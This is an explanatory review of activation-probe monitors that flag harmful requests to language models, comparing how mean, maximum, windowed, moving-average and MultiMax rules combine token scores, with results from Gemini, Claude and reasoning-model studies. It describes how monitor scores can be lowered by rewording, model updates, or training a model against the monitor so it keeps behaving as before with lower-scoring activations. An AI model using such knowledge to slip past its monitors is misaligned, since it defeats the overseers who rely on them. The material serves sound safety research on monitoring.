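# The robustness of activation monitors that depend on a few high-scoring tokens

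## How an activation monitor turns token scores into a verdict

An activation monitor is a small classifier attached to a large language model. As the model processes a text, the monitor uses the model's internal values, called activations, to score each token (a word or part of a word). It then combines the scores into one and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. Developers use such monitors to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a monitor of this kind screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their experiments informed the monitors Google now runs on its Gemini models.

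The harmful part of a text can be very short, such as one sentence in a long document or one line in a code file. Many monitors therefore let a few high-scoring tokens determine the verdict. The robustness of such a monitor depends on how it combines its token scores and on what it takes to lower those few high scores.

### From text to token scores

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. An activation reflects both the word and its context, so "shot" has one activation in a text about vaccines and another in a text about a robbery. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. They used activations from layer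 31, which they chose by testing on held-out parts of their training data.

A probe turns an activation into a score. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind to study networks that recognise images, and it remains the standard choice. If $x_t$ is the activation of token number $t$, the token score is

$$s_t = w \cdot x_t + b$$

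The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b$. The weight vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the token's activation lies along it. A higher score means a more suspicious token. The logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which people often read as a probability. A score of 0 becomes 0.5. The probe adds little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues count 8,192 operations per token for a simple probe, compared with about 140 billion for the model.

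To train the probe, researchers collect texts labelled harmful or harmless, run the language model on them, store the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Training the probe does not change the language model. The usual measure of mismatch is cross-entropy, which grows steeply when the probe is confident and wrong.

Training labels normally apply to a whole text and don't mark which tokens are harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two texts with the same innocent opening, one of which later turns harmful. Naive training teaches the probe to score the opening as harmful in one text and harmless in the other, which pushes its output towards 50% throughout the opening. They therefore weight the error at each position by the exponential of its current score. Positions with negative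 scores then add almost nothing to the total error, so the opening can stay low, while a high score anywhere in a harmless text adds a lot. The pattern of a few high scores over a low background therefore comes partly from how people train probes and partly from how harm appears in text.

### Thresholds and errors

Once a text has a single score, the monitor flags the text if that score is above the threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it doesn't flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the miss rate.

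Researchers often summarise a monitor in one number that covers every possible threshold, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

where $S^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen harmful text and $S^-$ that of a randomly chosen harmless one. It is the chance that the harmful text scores higher, with ties counting half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose this measure because it depends only on the order of the scores, which makes probes with different scales comparable.

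The same property makes AUROC a poor guide to how a monitor performs in use, where someone has to choose a single threshold. Gao tested monitors that combined activations with features of the visible text. Two of them reached AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but at thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate they caught only 64% and 72% of the target cases. In a third test, where an AI agent faced malicious instructions hidden in its tools' output, an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases.

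Because harmful texts are rare, even a 5% false-positive rate is too high for most purposes. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 produced about 12 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. If one text in a thousand were harmful, a monitor that caught every harmful text and flagged 1% of harmless ones would still produce about ten false alerts for every true one.

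Researchers commonly fix a low false-positive rate, set each monitor's threshold to meet it, and compare how many harmful texts each monitor catches. McKenzie and colleagues report results at 1%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A measurement at a single rate is noisy because it depends on a few harmless texts with unusually high scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, dealt with this by computing the area under the curve only between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the low rates more weight. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on misses, and 2 on false alarms for legitimate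 security questions that resemble attacks.

### The aggregation rules

An aggregation rule is the formula that turns the token scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$ of a text into one score $S$. The simplest takes the last token and ignores the others:

$$S = s_T$$

Some monitors use only the last activation because it can draw on everything earlier in the text, but it may not do so for the property the monitor is meant to detect. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to ensure that it did by appending a question about whether the text contained harmful biological information and reading the activation at the end of the question.

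The mean gives every token an equal say:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

An average of the token scores is steady because no single odd token can change it much. Its weakness is dilution, where many low scores hide a few high ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write that dangerous content may be only a small fraction of a long input, and noise then drowns out the signal.

Taking the maximum removes that problem entirely:

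$$S = \max_t \, s_t$$

A peak is a token, or a short run of tokens, whose score lies far above the rest. When a monitor uses the maximum token score, one peak is enough to raise the alarm, whatever surrounds it. The maximum is the purest example of a peak-based monitor, one whose aggregation rule lets one or a few peaks determine the verdict. However, it also makes every harmless token another opportunity for a false alarm. By Gao's general formula for repeated alarm opportunities, if each of $n$ independent chances has a false-positive rate of $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is already 40% at $p$ = 5% and $n$ = 10. By the same formula, keeping the false-positive rate at 1% for a text of 1,000 tokens requires a rate of about one in 100,000 per token. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real requirement is looser, but the threshold still has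 to rise as texts get longer.

A window mean is the average score over a short run of $M$ consecutive tokens. Taking the highest one gives a compromise between the mean and the maximum:

$$S = \max_t \, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} s_{t-k}$$

Some monitors average scores over a window of tokens and raise an alarm only when that average is high. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on means over 16 tokens, because otherwise a single token with a spuriously high score could flag a whole text. McKenzie and colleagues used 40-token windows.

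Softmax weighting keeps all the tokens but gives the high-scoring ones more weight:

$$S = \sum_t a_t s_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The weights add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how unequal they are. Near zero, the result approaches the maximum score, and at a very high temperature it approaches the mean. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, group softmax weighting with the maximum because a few high-scoring tokens can dominate the result in both. That is right for moderate lengths and low temperatures, but in a long enough text those few tokens may no longer dominate, as in the worked example below.

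Attention weighting separates how suspicious a token is from how much it counts. The probe learns a second set of weights, $q$, and uses it in place of the token score to set the weights:

$$S = \sum_t a_t s_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}}$$

McKenzie and colleagues plotted token scores and attention weights for individual texts. In one, "launder" and "money" had high scores and high attention weights, and the probe classified the text as high-stakes. In another, "jammer" had a high score, but most of the attention weight fell on more innocuous words, and the probe classified the text as low-stakes. An attention probe can therefore behave like a peak-based monitor or like an average, depending on what it learned and on the text.

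The exponential moving average is a running score that fades with distance:

$$E_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}, \qquad S = \max_t \, E_t$$

The running score starts at $E_0 = 0$. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the value that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used, the current token's score has a weight of one half, the previous token's a quarter, and so on. They passed each token score through the logistic function first, while Kramár and colleagues averaged the raw scores, as this section does. A monitor that follows a response as the model writes it has to store only one number between tokens, whereas a window mean requires the last $M$ scores.

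MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues designed for very long inputs, takes one maximum per head and adds them up:

$$S = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t \, (v_h \cdot y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it, and each head $h$ has its own learned weights $v_h$. One head might respond to a target and another to a method, and their maxima can fall on different tokens. The same team also built a hybrid that computes an attention-weighted average inside each ten-token window and takes the highest.

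### A worked example

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. Five of them score +8, the other 995 score −2, and the threshold is 0. The text might be an otherwise innocent code file with one harmful request in the middle.

| Aggregation rule | Five peaks side by side | Five peaks far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Last token (an ordinary one) | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | −1.95 | −1.95 |
| Maximum | +8 | +8 |
| Highest ten-token window mean | +3 | −1 |
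| Softmax weighting, temperature 1 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | +7.7 | +3 |
| MultiMax with a single head | +8 | +8 |

The same token scores can trigger an alarm under some rules but not others. Under the mean rule, the sign of the mean matters less than its distance from the mean of a harmless text. If every token scored −2, the mean would be −2, so the five peaks have raised it by 0.05, to −1.95. An operator could in principle catch the text by setting the threshold at −1.97, but this would work only if the means of harmless texts varied by less than a few hundredths of a point. A harmless text on a slightly sensitive subject could easily average −1.9 and trigger a false alarm.

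With window means, the outcome depends on the size of the window. When the five peaks are adjacent, a window of $M$ tokens that contains all of them has a mean of $50/M - 2$. That gives +3 for ten tokens and about +1.1 for sixteen, but −0.75 for forty. Any window longer than 25 tokens misses this passage at a threshold of 0. A ten-token window also misses it if the peaks are scattered so that the window holds only one of them, because its mean is then (8 − 9 × 2)/10 = −1. The exponential moving average still flags the passage in that case, because half of +8 plus half of −2 is +3. A smaller $\alpha$ would make it harder to trigger. At 0.1, five adjacent peaks bring the running score to about +2.1 and an isolated one only to −1.

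At 1,000 tokens, softmax weighting gives almost the same score as the maximum. Each peak has a weight proportional to $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ and each ordinary token one proportional to $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, so the five peaks together hold about 99% of the total weight. The ordinary tokens' share grows with their number, and in a text of a million tokens with the same five peaks, the peaks hold only about 10% and the score falls to about −1.0. The verdict flips at roughly 440,000 tokens. The long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' tests, which they built by surrounding coding requests with whole code repositories, averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A higher temperature can also flip the verdict. At 5, the setting that McKenzie and colleagues used, the original 1,000-token text scores about −1.6.

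The table omits attention because its result depends on the attention weights as well as the token scores. For the text to reach a score of 0, the five peaks must hold a fifth of the total weight. At 1,000 tokens, this requires each peak's attention value $q \cdot x_t$ to exceed an ordinary token's by about 3.9. At a million tokens, the gap must be about 10.8. Unlike a maximum, an attention probe therefore needs a larger gap in attention value between the harmful passage and the surrounding text as that text grows.

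### Three ways the scores might fall

Whenever the example ends in an alarm, the alarm depends on five of the thousand scores. Each score is $w \cdot x_t + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are fixed once the monitor is deployed. The scores can therefore fall only if the activations $x_t$ change, and these depend on the text and the model.

Changing the input is the most accessible way to change the activations, because it only requires writing a prompt. A person can reword, disguise or rearrange the text without altering the model or the probe. Small changes in wording can alter the verdict even when nobody intends them to. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, then reclassified it as low-stakes after they removed the word "emergency".

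Fine-tuning a model changes its activations for every text. When developers update a model to improve it or adapt it to a task, the old probe reads activations from a model it wasn't trained on. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), newly trained probes recovered most of the performance that the old ones had lost. The updated model's activations still distinguished the two kinds of text, but along a different direction from the $w$ that the old probe measured.

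The resulting shift can raise or lower scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed through 16 public model updates, with each threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 10 of their 18 main comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, in the worst case from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one it fell by at least half, which made the monitor more permissive than its operator intended. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. An update that adds the same amount to every score preserves the ranking but can push many texts over the threshold, and a developer who checks only the AUROC would miss this. Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controlled the update, and detection of one of three targeted categories of harm dropped in three of five runs.

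Finally, a developer can train the model against the monitor, for instance by penalising it whenever the monitor's score is high. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers and insisted that measurement must never influence the model, a condition that this training breaks. The model can escape the penalty by behaving better or by behaving as before with activations that score lower, and the penalty alone does not distinguish between the two. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the scores as a side effect, in a direction that depends on the new data, whereas training against the monitor rewards low scores directly. Under a peak-based rule, the model has to lower only its highest token scores.

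## The case for reading the highest-scoring tokens

The argument for peak-based monitors is that a few phrases can make a text harmful. A reply that explains how to make a poison, for example, consists mostly of ordinary words. *Safe responses matter* (2026), which proposes a detector for models that handle both images and text, claims more generally that a subset of tokens usually makes an output harmful, while many others remain neutral. Averaging over all the tokens therefore dilutes the signal, and the dilution increases with the length of the text.

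People who favor reading the highest-scoring tokens worry most about long inputs, such as a whole code repository with one added request for an attack tool. Kramár and colleagues designed MultiMax for such inputs, and their experiments on Gemini are the strongest evidence for this approach.

### Gemini and prompts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 3,175 training texts were almost all short: 1,928 attacks of under 10,000 tokens, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run with the lowest error on validation data. They also used the validation data, which contained no long texts, to set the thresholds.

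Each long attack surrounds a harmful request not used to train the probes with related public code. The request appears at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long texts have the same structure, but they contain ordinary coding requests from the short harmless test set. Comparing a monitor's false-positive rates on the short and long harmless sets therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the added code.

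| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless texts flagged | Long harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
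| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Attention, trained on long texts as well | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The mean and attention probes detected short attacks tolerably well but missed nearly all the long ones. Every rule that allows a short passage to determine the result caught at least 96% of the long attacks. The third row shows the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments.

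Small differences in the long-attack column mean little. Nearly all the published miss rates are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 long attacks, although the paper's appendix lists larger counts. With 231 attacks, MultiMax would have missed one and the selected probe seven.

The monitors also operate at different false-positive rates, so their miss rates are not directly comparable. The 20-head MultiMax caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long texts, and a monitor that flags so many would catch most attacks by chance. A second set of results allows a fairer comparison. For these, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a fifth of the weight when they chose the thresholds. One probe in that set, trained with attention in windows and then scored with the MultiMax rule, flagged 0.49% of harmless long texts and missed 4.76% of long attacks. The mean probe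 in the table flagged almost the same share of harmless texts but missed 99.13% of the attacks. On these long texts, the advantage of reading the highest-scoring tokens is far too large for differences in thresholds to explain.

### Why length affects the rules differently

Averaging over a prompt this long greatly dilutes the scores of a short harmful request. If the request has 50 tokens that each score 10 points above the background, it raises the mean score of a 500-token prompt by 1 point but that of a 900,000-token prompt by only about 0.0006 points.

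An attention probe could in principle avoid this by learning to give the request more weight. But as the worked example showed, the gap in attention value needed to do so grows with the length of the text, and training on short prompts does not require the larger gap. Kramár and colleagues write that they designed MultiMax because attention raised too many false alarms on long texts, but in their main results attention raised no false alarms and missed 87.88% of attacks.

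Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but the highest score among harmless tokens rises with text length. If harmless scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in a 1,000-token text and about 4.9 in a million-token text. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) proves a related result about attention in language models. In a simplified model with $N$ items, the relevant item stays ahead of the strongest distractor only if its margin grows like $\sqrt{\log N}$. This growth is slow, but a threshold chosen on short texts does not account for it.

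Under the same assumption of independence, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts would flag nearly every harmless million-token text. MultiMax's measured false-positive rate rose much less, from 0.3% to 7.76%, presumably because neighbouring tokens have similar scores and code is repetitive. This was still a 26-fold increase, while the mean probe's rate fell by half over the same change in length.

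MultiMax adds another risk because it sums the maximum from each head. In a long harmless text, one head's maximum may come from a comment about passwords and another's from a networking function thousands of lines away. The sum can then cross the threshold even though no single passage looks suspicious. More heads add more such terms, which may help explain the 82.14%. But MultiMax results varied greatly between training runs, so the number of heads is probably not the whole explanation.

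The windowed attention probe avoids much of both problems. Its weights add up to 1 within each ten-token window, so a harmful token shares weight with nine neighbours instead of 900,000. A stray high score also has to raise its window's weighted average, which is harder than setting a maximum on its own. The design builds on the highest window mean, a method McKenzie and colleagues introduced to activation probing.

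An automated search also found probe designs that use maximum values. Kramár and colleagues gave an ordinary attention probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. It tried about 2,500 designs. An early success was MultiMax with learned weights on the heads, and the final design combined the highest and lowest values across the text. It missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long texts. However, the search received some long texts as feedback, so its result on them is less surprising than the other probes' results.

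### How far the Gemini result reaches

The attention probe in the last row of the table had the ordinary architecture, but its training data included long texts. It missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of harmless long texts, about as good as any peak-based rule. Training was 22 times as expensive, because activations for texts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory and the team had to keep moving them in and out. Averaging with learned weights can therefore handle long texts if the training data includes them. Maxima and windows are more practical because they achieve something similar with short training texts.

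Attention probes offer only limited support for plain averaging. To catch a short request among 900,000 tokens, an attention probe almost certainly has to put much of its weight on a few of them, which makes it a peak-based monitor in practice. It learns this concentration from data, while MultiMax gets it from its formula.

Reading the highest-scoring tokens brought no clear benefit on short texts. MultiMax missed 15.31% of short attacks, slightly more than the mean probe and about 50% more than the attention probe. Kramár and colleagues also compared their designs on ordinary classification tasks, such as sorting news stories and judging ethical statements, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model. In these tasks, the training and test texts came from the same source. The attention probe had a typical AUROC of 0.983, and the MultiMax versions had 0.979. The team concluded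 that attention may be the best choice when the texts being monitored resemble the training texts.

The construction of the long attacks also favours rules that read the highest-scoring tokens. Each attack contains one short harmful request in a lot of harmless code, so the harm is concentrated in a small part of the text. Someone could instead spread an attack over many innocent-looking files, and these results don't show which rule would catch it.

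The longer texts also have a smaller harmful share, so length and dilution change together. External classifiers can fail on long texts too. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge the same texts, and it missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. *LongGuard* (2026) separates the effects of length and dilution for external classifiers. Its main benchmark surrounds a short harmful sample with neutral text. Its control repeats the harmful sample until it fills the target length, which tests length without dilution.

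The table gives a partial answer for the probes. The windowed probe caught 97% of the long attacks while flagging about 1% of harmless long texts, so the signal was still in the activations. If length alone had erased it, no aggregation rule could have recovered it. The mean lost the signal by diluting it.

### A result that changed on correction

A second line of evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The first version of *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, May 2026) seemed to provide strong evidence for reading the highest-scoring tokens. Maximum pooling reached AUROCs of up to 95%, while average pooling and the last token were close to chance (50%). Chrabąszcz and colleagues attributed the gap to dilution, since most tokens in a chain of thought have nothing to do with harm.

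In the current version, maximum pooling reaches 92.5% averaged over all comparisons, average pooling 91.3% and the last token 72.0%. The earlier near-chance result for averaging came from a rounding error. The averaging probe compares two numbers in the thousands that differ by about 1, and the original evaluation stored them in a format that, at this size, can only represent values 8 to 16 apart. Rounding erased the difference that determined the verdict. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues recomputed the scores at higher precision, averaging no longer scored near chance.

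The study tests whether a probe can predict from the prompt and the chain of thought that the final response will be harmful. It covers seven models (one Llama, four Qwen3 and two Gemma 4) with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, the team trained probes on four kinds of data, from labelled examples in a fixed template to the model's own reasoning, giving 28 comparisons. The last token came third in all of them, behind the maximum and the average. The maximum beat the average in 18 comparisons and lost in the other 10, sometimes by a wide margin. For the larger Gemma model with template data, the average reached 90.3% and the maximum 81.7%.

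Averaging may have done so well because the texts were short. Half the chains of thought in the harmfulness tests had between 448 and 719 tokens, while the long Gemini prompts were more than a thousand times as long. A harmful passage of 50 tokens would make up about a twelfth of a typical chain, which is enough to change the average noticeably.

The probes in this comparison also differ in more than their aggregation rules. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' maximum probe is a small neural network, while their average and last-token probes use a simpler statistical classifier. The maximum probe transforms each activation into a new list of numbers, keeps the largest value for each entry across the text, and classifies the resulting list, rather than taking the highest token score. One entry may come from the tenth token and another from the four-hundredth, so a high final score can depend on evidence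 from many places in the text.

The same team found useful information in how the probe's output changes over the course of a text. They recorded the output after every token and trained a second classifier on features of that curve, such as its average, trend and final value. In the 34 tests where the original probe had an AUROC below 70%, the second classifier raised it by 21.7 points on average, but it gave no average improvement where the original probe was above 80%. For harmfulness, the most useful features described where the curve settled at the end, which the height of a single peak doesn't show.

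### How many tokens carry the signal

Taking the maximum token score works, so the highest-scoring tokens are enough for detection. The other tokens may still be informative, because a maximum would also work if every token in a harmful passage scored high. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and then measures how concentrated the signal is.

They studied everyday concepts rather than harm, using images and three collections of text. The text concepts were counterclaims and rebuttals in student essays, topics in software reviews, and emotions in online comments padded with neutral sentences. These datasets mark where each text expresses the concept, so they could compare the scores of tokens inside the marked passages with those of tokens from texts that lack the concept.

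Most tokens inside the passages did not stand out, but many samples contained at least one that did. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the image patches that showed a given material scored higher than 98% of unrelated patches, and the shares for text were generally lower. Goldberg and colleagues scored each sample by its highest-scoring token and varied the detection threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5–10% of the tokens inside the passages exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold caught more of these tokens but also too many unrelated ones.

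The maximum also beat the alternatives on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. These are the results for text with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct:

| Rule | Essays | Software reviews | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Last token | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Mean of token scores | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Mean activation with its own probe | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
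| Maximum | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The fourth row is the fairest test of averaging because the team trained a separate probe on averaged activations. This probe still did worse than taking the maximum token score, but by a smaller margin.

Goldberg and colleagues offer an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model passes information between tokens. They consider a part of the model that looks for a concept and adds more of the same concept wherever it finds it. If $s_i$ is the concept score of token $i$ at one layer, its score at the next is

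$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij} s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. A token with a high score gives more weight to other high-scoring tokens, so it receives a larger addition than a token with a low score. They prove that the gap $\Delta$ between any two tokens then grows to

$$\Delta' = (1 + \lambda\gamma \bar V)\,\Delta$$

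where $\bar V$ is an attention-weighted variance of the scores and is always positive when the two scores differ. If the attention-weighted scores are skewed towards high values, gaps near the top grow fastest. A few tokens therefore pull away from the rest, until attention concentrates so heavily on the extremes that relative differences fade again. The team found parts that behave in this way for every concept and model they studied, and disabling them shrank the gap between the top scores and the rest more than disabling random ones did.

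If this account holds for harm, the peaks in an activation monitor come partly from the language model itself, as well as from the probe's training and the location of harm in the text. But the account doesn't explain where the first differences between tokens come from, and it simplifies everything else that happens in a layer. The threshold experiment always used the maximum score, so it could show which single tokens are reliable evidence on their own, but not whether many slightly raised scores would together be reliable evidence.

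Scoring a text by its highest-scoring token sometimes works better than averaging over all its tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the two rules for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings when the detector pooled raw activations, but better in all twelve when a small neural network first transformed each token's activation. With Llama-3.3-70B on trivia questions, this step raised the maximum's score from 0.880 to 0.937, while the mean's barely changed, from 0.913 to 0.911. The mean was still close behind, which would be unlikely if the signal were confined to a few tokens. The best rule can also depend on the subject. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the maximum worked best for social and governance topics, and the last token worked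 best for environmental ones.

The highest-scoring tokens may not be the words that a human reader would pick out. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models partly summarised the sentiment of a sentence at its punctuation marks. It argues that every choice of position or aggregation rule assumes something about where a signal is readable.

Reading the highest-scoring tokens also has to match the way the probe was trained. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a probe's direction on last tokens only, then applied it to every token and took the maximum score. This did worse than reading the last token in every case. The paper attributes the loss to the mismatch and notes that it did not test a direction fitted on all tokens.

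*Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that a safety probe trained on final tokens missed some harmful prompts whose scores were high earlier in the text but faded by the end. Taking the maximum score over all positions was too noisy to be useful. A method that classified the whole sequence of activations, based on whether it looked more like those of harmful or harmless prompts, recovered 236 of the 250 misses on a Llama model and 310 of the 328 on OLMo 3.

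## The case for requiring evidence from many tokens

Critics of peak-based monitors argue that a high score on one token is often a reaction to the word itself. The name of a toxin can score high in a crossword clue as well as in a request to make the toxin. If one such token is enough to raise the alarm, the monitor detects vocabulary rather than intent. The most direct version of this argument comes from He and colleagues, who want a monitor to raise the alarm only when several stretches of a text support it.

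### Words that raise and lower the score

McKenzie and colleagues found the false alarm about emergency exit doors when they wrote difficult prompts by hand to test the limits of their attention probe. Jokes sometimes lowered the scores of high-stakes prompts instead, and so did ethical-sounding language, as in prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

McKenzie and colleagues had tried to prevent such errors. According to their summary, they trained a simple classifier based only on which words each training example contained, then discarded the examples it classified most confidently. This removed examples whose stakes were obvious from words like "emergency" or "trivial". Some cues remained, and phrases such as "minor wound" could still mislead the probe when the stakes were high.

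An attention probe made these errors, so they can't all come from taking a maximum. Comparing aggregation rules gives more direct evidence. Across six outside datasets, the attention, softmax and mean probes did best. The maximum and the highest mean over a 40-token window did worse, probably because the stakes of a situation often depend on the whole conversation. These two rules did nearly as well only on a set of medical dialogues, where particular words may reveal the stakes. But using all the tokens did not solve false alarms, because the team's best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

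*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a similar weakness in probes for malicious prompts. The probes relied mainly on trigger words and instruction phrasing, and they separated malicious from harmless text poorly once the experiments controlled for these patterns.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) measured how much a shared topic matters. He had language models write pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form, one asking for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work, and kept 450 pairs after checking them by hand. His probes took the largest value of each activation entry across the tokens and measured the result along one direction. He trained them on openly harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and set thresholds that caught about 95% of the harmful ones.

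On new requests of the broad kind, the probes for five models reached AUROCs of at least 0.996. On the main set of 70 pairs, their AUROCs fell to 0.701–0.860. The probes still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83–93% of the time, so the scores partly reflected intent, but topic affected them more.

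Schwarz's other tests suggest that the training data caused much of the problem. Classifiers that used only the text's words or letter sequences reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, so vocabulary alone was almost enough to pass it, but they were close to chance on the pairs. Probes that averaged activations over all tokens did better, catching 87–97% of harmful requests and flagging 13–26% of harmless ones, but they also used different training data and a different fitting method. When Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs, using only the last token of each request, they reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they had not seen. With suitable training examples, a probe can therefore learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without combining scores from many tokens.

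### Scoring stretches instead of tokens

Such examples take a lot of work to collect, and a probe's designer can also change how training treats isolated high scores. The probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Anthropic combines the two positions by discounting isolated high scores while still searching for the highest-scoring stretch of a text.

During training, the probe uses activations from all the model's layers to score each token. It then replaces each token's score with $\bar s_t$, the mean score over the 16-token window ending at that token. A single token that scores 10 points above its neighbours raises this mean by about 0.6 points, while 16 such tokens in a row raise it by 10.

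Next, the training procedure computes an error at every position from the 16th onwards. This is the cross-entropy $\ell(y, \bar s_t)$ between the window mean and the label of the whole exchange, where $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The exponential weighting introduced earlier combines these errors into one total:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y, \bar s_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar s_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar s_j/\tau}}$$

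The weights have the same form as those in the softmax aggregation rule, but they determine how much each position counts in training rather than how much each token counts in the verdict. The team set the temperature $\tau$ to 1.

Suppose a harmful exchange opens with 900 innocent positions whose window means are −4, followed by 100 harmful positions at +2. Every position is labeled "harmful", so each position in the opening has a large error, about 4.0. Without weights, the average error would be about 3.6, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the opening's scores up. With the weights, the opening has about 2% of the influence and the average error is only about 0.2, so the opening's scores can stay low.

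The same formula heavily penalises spikes in harmless exchanges. If one window mean out of 1,000 is +3 and the rest are −4, that one position has about half the total weight, and its contribution to the error rises from 0.003 to 1.6. This matches how the monitor is used, where one false alarm is enough to block a response. Weighting positions by the score's absolute value would not achieve this, because it would also penalise confidently low scores before the harm begins.

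Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested smoothing and weighting, separately and together, on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges from people whom Anthropic had asked to break its safeguards. At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, attacks succeeded most often against the version with neither, less often with either one, and least often with both. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse.

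Training on the highest window score so far, which is closer to a pure maximum, also did worse. This may be because each training example then adjusts the probe through only one position, so the probe learns little from the rest of the text.

The improvement from smoothing shows that single spikes are not reliable evidence, and the improvement from weighting suggests that some positions are more informative than others. The finished probe flags an exchange as soon as an exponential moving average of its scores crosses the threshold. It is still peak-based, because one stretch of high scores can be enough to trigger a flag, but that stretch has to last longer than a word.

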